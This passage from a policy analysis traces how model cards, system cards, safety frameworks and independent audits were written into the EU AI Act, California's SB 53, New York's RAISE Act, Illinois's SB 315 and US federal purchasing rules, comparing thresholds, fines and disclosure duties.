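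For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Act kept the model card sections that describe what the model is, what it was trained on and what it is for. It dropped or weakened those on how well the model works, for whom, and what might go wrong. Developers had made much the same selection on their own. In Liang and colleagues' sample, most cards had a section on training, but few covered limitations or evaluation. By the test in Article 15, the EU codified the model card as developers filled it in, which was much less complete than the one Mitchell and colleagues had designed.

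The table makes the loss of evaluation results look a little clearer than it is. Article 53 requires every provider's documentation to include "the results of its evaluation", with Annex XI as the minimum. But the part of Annex XI that applies to every provider has no entry for results. The provider of a model without systemic risk must therefore document some results for the AI Office, though the annex doesn't specify how many or in what form. An agency with enough authority can close this kind of gap by asking for more.

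The additions are extensive, especially for high-risk systems. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) reviewed model cards, FactSheets, Meta's system cards and several other templates, and concluded that none fully covers the documentation the Act requires. They had a reason to find gaps, since they were introducing their own templates, but Annex IV does require things that the original card has no place for, such as a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Their three templates cover data, models and applications, roughly the three objects for which separate groups had proposed documents in 2018.

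*Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) adapts the model card to the law. A Compliance Card records facts relevant to the Act in machine-readable form, so that a program can combine the cards for a system, its models and its datasets and predict whether the whole complies. The templates were designed for developers to add to the top of an existing Hugging Face card. The paper cites the Commission's impact assessment, which estimated that reviewing the documents for one kind of high-risk system would take between one and two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500. Researchers, who had earlier offered templates that lawmakers could borrow from, were now building new ones from the lawmakers' list.

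### Who may read the documents

Mitchell and colleagues wanted each released model to come with a card that anyone could read. Under Article 53, most of the same information goes instead to the AI Office and business customers, and confidentiality rules protect trade secrets. The main exception is a public summary of the training data, which has a different history. The Transparency Chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation "in whole or in part", but requires them to publish a contact address where the AI Office and business customers can request it.

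The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that customers come first because companies that build on a general-purpose model need to understand it, both to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties. They still get less information than the regulator. The European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the model's architecture, licence and data sources, and practical details such as the maximum size of an input. It omits computing power, energy use, the number of data points and the reasons for design choices. It also omits evaluation results, so a customer who wants them has to rely on Article 53's more general promise of a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

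The safety and security model report is the EU document closest to a modern system card. It describes the model's capabilities, the risks the developer assessed, the role of outside evaluators and the safeguards. It must also explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, which system cards often leave implicit. But the public sees at most a redacted summary, and only to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

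There are decent reasons to keep such a report confidential. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could help someone build one, and a developer may be franker with a regulator than with its competitors. But confidentiality doesn't resolve Samuel Marks's complaint about Grok 4, because the AI Office could check the tests while outsiders, including Marks, would have to trust it.

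So the EU made documentation binding without making publication binding. Companies that publish full system cards in Europe are still mostly following a norm.

### Results by group

For high-risk systems, the Act keeps part of Mitchell and colleagues' main demand, separate results for different groups of people. Annex IV requires "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the system is meant to be used, along with measures of potentially discriminatory impact and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 13 also requires the instructions given to buyers to include, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups. Neither provision mentions combinations of groups, so a provider could report separate figures for women and for older people and miss a failure specific to older women, the kind of problem the original card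 was designed to reveal.

For general-purpose models, only the entry on methods for detecting biases in the data remains. A reasonable argument for this division of labour is that the supplier of a model with thousands of uses can't easily say in advance how accurately it will sort job applications from different groups, while the company that sells a hiring tool can test exactly that. OpenAI's GPT-4 card made a similar argument when it told anyone allocating jobs with the model to evaluate it across groups first. The weakness is that a bias in the underlying model may reappear in every tool built on it, and each toolmaker has to find it separately.

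Since July 2026 the law has at least made such tests easier. Breaking down results by ethnicity or health requires sensitive personal data, which European privacy law restricts. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had permission to use such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends that permission to providers of other AI systems and models, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. A developer of a general-purpose model may therefore run the tests that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, but the annexes don't require it to.

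### Computing power and energy

Two of the additions to the model card, computing power and energy use, fit the definition of progressive development well. Hardly any of the cards Liang and colleagues examined covered environmental impact. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute from its technical report, citing competition and safety. The EU went against the leading developer's practice on these items.

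The AI Office needs the figure for computing power because the threshold for systemic risk depends on it. Annex XI also makes the figure possible to check, since it asks for the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For a common type of language model, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations used in training, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model learned from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. If a company reported those two numbers along with a much lower total, the AI Office would have grounds to ask why. The approximation leaves out some kinds of training, so it can raise a suspicion but not settle it.

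Energy consumption is harder to check. A provider may report a "known or estimated" figure, and if consumption is unknown, it may base the estimate on computing power. Two companies could easily estimate in different ways, so Article 53 lets the Commission set methods of measurement and calculation to make the results comparable and verifiable.

### Who put the provisions in

Annex IV came first, in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, which already included both the datasheets and the accuracy figures for specific groups. Gebru and colleagues' paper had been public for three years by then, so the drafters could have taken the word "datasheets" from it or, like Gebru and colleagues, from engineering. As is normal for a statute, none of the Act's binding provisions names a researcher or a paper, so vocabulary is the main evidence of borrowing.

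The 2021 proposal contained nothing on general-purpose AI. Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that few people outside the field had heard of it, and that ChatGPT appeared over a year later. But the Council, which represents national governments, included general-purpose systems in a draft of November 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation for the later rules. The Council's official position of December 2022 kept general-purpose systems in the text but left the detailed requirements to a later act of the Commission.

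The European Parliament went much further in June 2023. It wanted developers of "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models, to write technical documentation and instructions for the companies that built on them, and to register each model in a public EU database. The entries would have covered capabilities and limitations, computing power, training time and performance on standard tests. This would have been closer to a compulsory, public model card than anything in the final Act. Parliament's text also included the encouragement for open-source developers, referring to "model and data cards".

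In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed a system of self-regulation in which model cards, mentioned by name, would be compulsory. Developers would have had to produce a card for every foundation model, based on their own community's best practices, with no sanctions at first. This rule was weak by Abbott and colleagues' scales, although it used the term "model card". In December 2023 the negotiators instead agreed on binding documentation backed by fines, and the term remained only in the recital. They also dropped Parliament's proposed public database entries for these models.

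The Code's drafters had the closest links to the research. The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the writing, with a first draft in November 2024 and a final text in July 2025. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, chaired the work on transparency. One of the vice-chairs was Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who had co-led the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored developers on 100 indicators of openness. The index's first paper cites both model cards and datasheets. The Transparency Chapter cites the Act's articles and annexes as the basis for its commitments, so the research reached the Form mostly through the people who wrote it and the annexes they had to follow.

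No single body codified these practices. The Commission introduced the requirement to report results by group, and Parliament pushed for public records but didn't get them. The duty on general-purpose models came from the final negotiations, and outside experts turned it into a form that a company can fill in.

### The position in December 2026

Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce its duties for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to take corrective measures and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

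The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. But the office can learn about problems in several ways, including a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that think a model's documentation falls short.

On 24 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready.

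*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. Several campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to move from requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

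The rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An explainer, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months and notes that the amendment did not roll back any rules that already applied. The amending regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments as reasons for the delay. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, which was due in August 2025. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, supply the information required by Annex IV on a simplified form.

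The delay most affects the part of the original model card that Mitchell and colleagues argued for hardest, reporting accuracy for specific groups. This requirement appears in Annex IV but not in Annexes XI or XII, so it will not bind any AI developer under the Act before December 2027.

The Omnibus also changed how widely the Code can apply. The original Act let the Commission approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. Under the amended paragraph, the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. For now, the Form applies only to the companies that chose it, while Article 53 also applies to the others.

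## How US law took up system cards and safety frameworks

California's S.B. 53 went further than the EU by naming the system card and the model card in a binding provision, and by requiring developers to publish the information instead of sending it to a regulator. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with largely the same text.

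### The transparency report

S.B. 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model with a trillion parameters would cross S.B. 53's threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

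Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists what this basic report must contain:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
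- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

An employee could write this in an afternoon. It covers most of the intended use section of Mitchell and colleagues' template and a little of the model details section, but leaves out training data, performance and limitations.

A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that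 the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. These summaries resemble the safety sections of a system card from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some guides to the law blur the two tiers. METR's comparison of state laws and the law firm alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) both describe the transparency report as a duty of large developers. The difference matters for a well-funded start-up with little revenue, which could train an enormous model and have to publish only the basic facts. It might not be fined for withholding even those, since the act's fines apply only to large developers. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the lighter report for developers with revenue below $500 million among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million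 to $1 million.

A developer that publishes the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card" complies with the act. The act defines neither kind of card, so the document's name has no legal effect. A developer that already writes system cards can keep using them, without producing a second document for the state, as long as they contain every required item.

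The clause keeps the industry's system card but changes what happens when a company omits it. In the spring of 2025, Google excused a missing card by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". S.B. 53 replaces both judgements with definitions. Whether GPT-4.1 counted would depend on how much computing power OpenAI had used to train it, including later fine-tuning, not on whether the company had a better model. Google might have a slightly stronger case, because the act exempts a release whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. But that exemption would be hard to apply to a model that the public was using for ordinary work.

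### A company's own framework as law

S.B. 53 also requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the law's name for a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. Several appeared in the responsible scaling policies of 2023: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protections for models that reach them, review before deployment, and security for model weights. Others concern outside assessors, safety incidents, internal governance and the risks of using a model inside the company.

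The act doesn't set any thresholds or say which protections are good enough. But a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

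If a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, S.B. 53 obliges the company to keep that promise. The law does not itself require such testing, so a competitor that never made the promise may lawfully skip it. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, obligation is high, but the developer has to supply most of the precision.

One drawback is that a company can reduce its risk of breaking its commitments by making fewer of them, as its lawyers will probably notice. The act limits this a little by requiring every framework to address all ten topics. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Under the voluntary system, a company could revise its policy without explaining why. The justifications will give researchers the kind of record that Finnemore and Sikkink look for,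 though compulsory justifications are weaker evidence of a norm than voluntary ones.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that barely qualifies as large, while the EU's maximum fine is 3% of revenue. But a developer could commit several violations, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would be embarrassing whatever the fine.

Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. In a September 2025 press release, *What They Are Saying*, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted that the bill's disclosures were "more high level" than those the EU requires, but argued that making them public would produce greater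 accountability.

### The California report

Wiener had also written S.B. 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That month the governor asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice on suitable guardrails. Their group published its final advice, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know about their models and others can check it. It doesn't argue for or against any bill.

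The California law drew on the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, and two of the report's writers also worked on documents that predate the law. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, was a vice-chair for the transparency chapter of the EU's code. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a member of the report's writing group, co-wrote the original model card paper with eight others.

Several of the findings at the start of S.B. 53 repeat key principles from Bommasani and colleagues almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency. The legislature's version of that sentence omits only third-party evaluations. Under the act, large developers must accordingly describe how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to hire any.

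The two texts seem to disagree about what companies were already doing. The legislature said the major developers had voluntarily made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", though some reported too little or too inconsistently. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the industry "has not yet coalesced around norms for transparency". They relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks, 31% for openness about how they reduced those risks, and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use.

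Most leading companies had published a framework by 2025, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged, but what the companies disclosed still varied a great deal. By the International Law Commission's test, the duty to have a public framework is codification, because it follows extensive practice. The fixed list of ten topics and the fines for companies that break their own promises are closer to progressive development.

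California's S.B. 53 left out the promise companies had made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Under the law, such a promise binds a company only if the company puts it in its own framework.

Bommasani and colleagues thought lawmakers could act before a norm settled. One of their examples is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959. The US government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, over the car industry's opposition. In 1984, 65% of Americans in a *Washington Post* poll still opposed laws requiring people to wear them, but hardly anyone questions the belts today. If AI documentation followed the same course, the law would come long before general acceptance.

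### Who the codifiers were

Legislators and governors made the rules binding, so they are the codifiers in the strict sense, but outside groups gave them a lot of help. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means that it helps to draft the text and campaigns for it. Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored S.B. 53. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described the signing as the end of a "multi-year campaign of advocacy". These groups were norm entrepreneurs and also helped to codify the rules.

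The promoters said explicitly that they were writing existing practice into law. Wiener's office said that S.B. 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field", naming Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had made them. Encode AI (2025) had used nearly the same words in July, when Wiener added the transparency provisions to the bill. But in the headline of its press release, Encode said that the amendments would codify the *recommendations* of Newsom's experts. Codifying expert advice is different from codifying a company's promise, because the company may never have followed the advice.

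The promoters also had a political reason to describe the act as codification. After the veto of S.B. 1047, a bill was easier to defend if it asked companies only for what they had already promised. That description is fair for the frameworks and the cards, but less so for the rest of the act, including the duty to report safety incidents to the state.

Companies talked less about their own practices than about who should regulate them. Dougherty reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety. She also saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in "advancing aligned frameworks", which could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". These remarks supported matching laws, but they don't show whether OpenAI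 thought the bill described what it already did.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before Wiener announced his transparency provisions for S.B. 53, but the two texts later converged. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the original article. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes several of the changes, including the separate tiers for frontier developers and large frontier developers, as aligning the act with California's.

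The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's finding about industry best practice with only small changes, and has the same ten topics and the same clause on system cards and model cards. However, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a California one must describe how the developer "approaches" it. New York also created an office to administer the act and gave it power to write rules and consider further disclosure requirements, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions. New York therefore delegates more on Abbott and colleagues' scales.

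Illinois copied California more directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced in February 2026, even included a public computing project called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute. Edly-Allen then moved to another bill, SB 315, and filed the first of four floor amendments to it on 11 May. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

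The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps the clause on system cards, which excuses a developer from writing a separate report, but requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The clause probably doesn't excuse them from this formatting rule, which is in a separate paragraph. Illinois also added annual independent audits, which neither of the other states requires.

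| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Transparency report | By the time of deployment | Same | Same |
| Explanation of framework changes | Within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
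| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Act takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

In December 2026, only California's duties are in force. Illinois's framework requirement starts later, but this makes little practical difference because California law already requires large developers to publish a framework, which people in Illinois can also read.

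### Whether three near-copies make a cascade

Three states are far fewer than one-third of the fifty. Few others had tried to pass AI safety laws by 2025, when MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted a dozen AI safety bills in nine states. It was following 1,102 AI bills that session, 320 of them about deepfakes.

The share of states may be the wrong measure, though, because some states matter much more than others. Many of the leading developers are based in California. Legislators estimated that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market, according to Dougherty. A developer is also unlikely to write a separate system card for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine therefore concludes that the three laws have created "a de facto national compliance standard". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead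 calls the state laws an "emerging patchwork". The two law firms emphasise different parts of the same statutes, which share core duties but differ in their deadlines, agencies and audit rules.

The Illinois frontier AI bill had a campaign behind it in the state, whereas later adopters in a cascade act without one. The best evidence for a cascade is how easily the bill passed. Less than two years after Newsom's veto, no member of the Illinois House voted against it. But the same network was still persuading legislators. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, helped to shape the bill, and his organisation had co-sponsored S.B. 53. The main legislators also know each other well enough to campaign together. In September 2026, Wiener, Assemblymember Alex Bores of New York and Representative Daniel Didech of Illinois jointly asked AI companies for a verified agreement to pace development (Office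 of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026).

The promoters also did not mainly argue that a responsible state ought to have such a law. At the Illinois signing, Governor JB Pritzker criticised Congress and the president, who he said should be passing similar legislation. Edly-Allen said that Illinois would not wait for Congress. Matching laws are cheaper for companies to follow than different ones, which is why Bommasani and colleagues had recommended harmonising state rules. A state could copy California's text to save developers trouble, or to win their support, without feeling any pressure from other states.

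The desire for status probably played some part. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) presents the act as further establishing the state as a world leader in safe and trustworthy AI. This fits Petrova's argument that ambitions to lead can drive the early part of a cascade. Such ambitions explain California's decision better than Illinois's, since Illinois could claim to lead only on audits.

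On balance, the three laws look more like a coordinated campaign for a common standard than a norm cascade. The campaign's success could even slow the spread of such laws to other states. Once developers publish their frameworks and system cards for California, residents of a fourth state can read them too, so passing its own law would mainly give that state the power to sue.

### Federal purchasing

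The federal government has no equivalent of S.B. 53, but its agencies must now ask for cards when they buy large language models. Under the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum of 11 December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an agency seeking bids "must request" from the vendor an acceptable use policy, "model, system, and/or data cards", guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

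The memorandum has a different purpose from the state laws. It carries out President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The budget office expects cards to help buyers judge this, because cards often summarise a model's training, risks and test scores. For some uses, an agency may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. Federal buyers are therefore supposed to use cards to check for political slant, whereas Mitchell and colleagues were concerned with uneven performance across groups.

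The duty to ask falls on the agency. Because this is a customer's demand rather than a general law, a vendor that doesn't want federal business can ignore it. It goes further than S.B. 53 in covering purchases of language models of any size. It doesn't apply to models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence or to national security systems, though the budget office encourages the same approach for those systems. Since the wording is "and/or", any one of the three kinds of card is enough, and the budget office notes that vendors rarely produce all three. The office also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights.

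Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism applies to nearly any rule that relies on cards, since the developer normally writes them. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, proposed a standard contract clause for language models. The draft exempts trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

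## Safeguards that law demanded before companies practised them

Companies mostly adopted system cards and safety frameworks before legislators made them compulsory. For independent audits, the legal requirement came first. Illinois will require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year from 2028, although hardly any had done so voluntarily. Incident reports, training-data summaries and shutdown powers don't follow the usual order either, for different reasons.

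| Safeguard | Who proposed it for AI | Developers doing it before a law | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit of compliance | Academics, then the drafters of S.B. 1047 | Almost none | Created the duty in Illinois |
| Incident report to a government | Researchers, borrowing from aviation and cybersecurity | Almost none, though some published accounts of misuse | Took up an existing idea and created the duty |
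| Public summary of training data | The European Parliament | A minority, mostly open research projects | Created the duty in the EU |
| Emergency shutdown | Researchers, then the drafters of S.B. 1047 | Companies could switch off models they hosted, but no outsider could order it | Nothing binding yet |

### Two kinds of audit

One kind of audit tests how a system behaves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) gives the example of a flight-booking program that American Airlines shared with other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program always listed American's flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president didn't deny it, and told Congress that this was the competitive reason for building the system. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica ran a similar test on COMPAS,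 software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, and reported that it was biased against Black people.

The other kind of audit checks whether an organisation follows its rules, as accountants do when they check a company's books. In *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023), Jakob Mökander and colleagues separated the two kinds for language models and proposed "governance audits" of the company, "model audits" of the model before release, and "application audits" of the products built on it.

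Frontier developers had some experience of outside testing, since OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center examine GPT-4. Outside checks on a developer's own procedures were much rarer and were not yet an industry practice. Anthropic's scaling policy of October 2024 promised that a third party would review, roughly once a year, whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures.

### The audit clause from S.B. 1047 to Illinois

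S.B. 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made such reviews compulsory. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, lists S.B. 1047's requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards, and each developer would have had to hire an auditor to check that it complied with the act.

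The fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat, compared with $1 million per violation under S.B. 53.

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that the bill took no account of whether people used a model in high-risk settings. He didn't single out audits or shutdown, so we can infer little from the veto about his view of either.

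S.B. 53 had no audit clause until the Assembly committee added one in July 2025. The clause would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The committee knew that such audits were not yet an established practice and hoped that a distant deadline would make them one.

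The committee presented the clause as carrying out the advice of Newsom's experts, but the experts had argued for something broader. Bommasani and colleagues gave three reasons for having third parties test models: thousands of people are willing to look for risks, they come from more varied backgrounds than a developer's staff, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. The clause instead required a yearly check of the developer's procedures by one auditing firm, which provides some of the independence but very little of the scale or diversity.

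Newsom signed S.B. 53 that September without the audit requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its September analysis that the bill had changed to address opponents' concerns, and removing the audit was probably one of the concessions. California bills on health care AI and companion chatbots also lost their audit clauses. By July 2026, according to the committee, California had enacted no requirement for independent AI audits despite numerous attempts.

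The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, in a letter opposing another bill, called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures and nobody to discipline a bad auditor. The objection is fair, since a careless audit could reassure people who ought to be worried. But it could remain true indefinitely, because few firms will train AI auditors while no developer has to hire one.

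Illinois went ahead with an audit requirement anyway in SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. The bill gives auditors less time than California's draft did. A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly requires an audit of a developer's compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

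Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing every new model for help with biological weapons, and to adding protections if the model scores above 60%. The auditor has to check whether staff ran the test and, if the score was 65%, added the protections. The law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether 60% was a sensible limit, repeat the test or judge whether the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents, but the law doesn't mention running the model. This is what Mökander and colleagues call a governance audit.

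The same section does let the auditor examine substance in one way, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that the test results contradicted the published summary would have to report a deviation. But statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time, and that exemption would probably cover most disagreements about risk.

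Auditor independence is also a problem, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bars each from having a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor may still want to be hired again the next year.

The committee describes two proposals from June 2026 that go further. Under the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, licensed organisations would check a developer's compliance twice a year and assess whether its framework is adequate. Anthropic proposed that evaluators get access to a developer's most capable models and publish a review of its risk report, including any disagreement with its conclusions. In a separate essay, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block the release of models that fail safety tests, as aviation regulators can with aircraft.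 In 2024 Anthropic had only wanted to prototype a testing system, because it wasn't yet obvious what standards would be appropriate, but by June 2026 it was campaigning for a stricter rule than any legislature had passed.

The industry was still only talking about a common system. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in July 2026 that the United States lead a standards body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

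### California's voluntary verifiers

California next tried to build an AI auditing profession without requiring anyone to use it. Newsom signed S.B. 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove one, for example over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

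The act explicitly doesn't require developers to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. But it gives them one small reason to consider it. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

An earlier version of the act would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final act drops the commission and relies on the agency and on working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

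A companion law, A.B. 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The registered auditors assess whether a system complies with state law, while the verification organisations of S.B. 813 assess its risks. California recognises both kinds of audit but requires neither, whereas Illinois requires only the compliance audit.

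S.B. 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria, but Newsom brought the date forward to 1 May 2027, eight months before the first audits in Illinois can begin. Illinois doesn't require auditors to have California's approval, but a developer looking for a credible auditor might well start with those that have it.

### Incident reports

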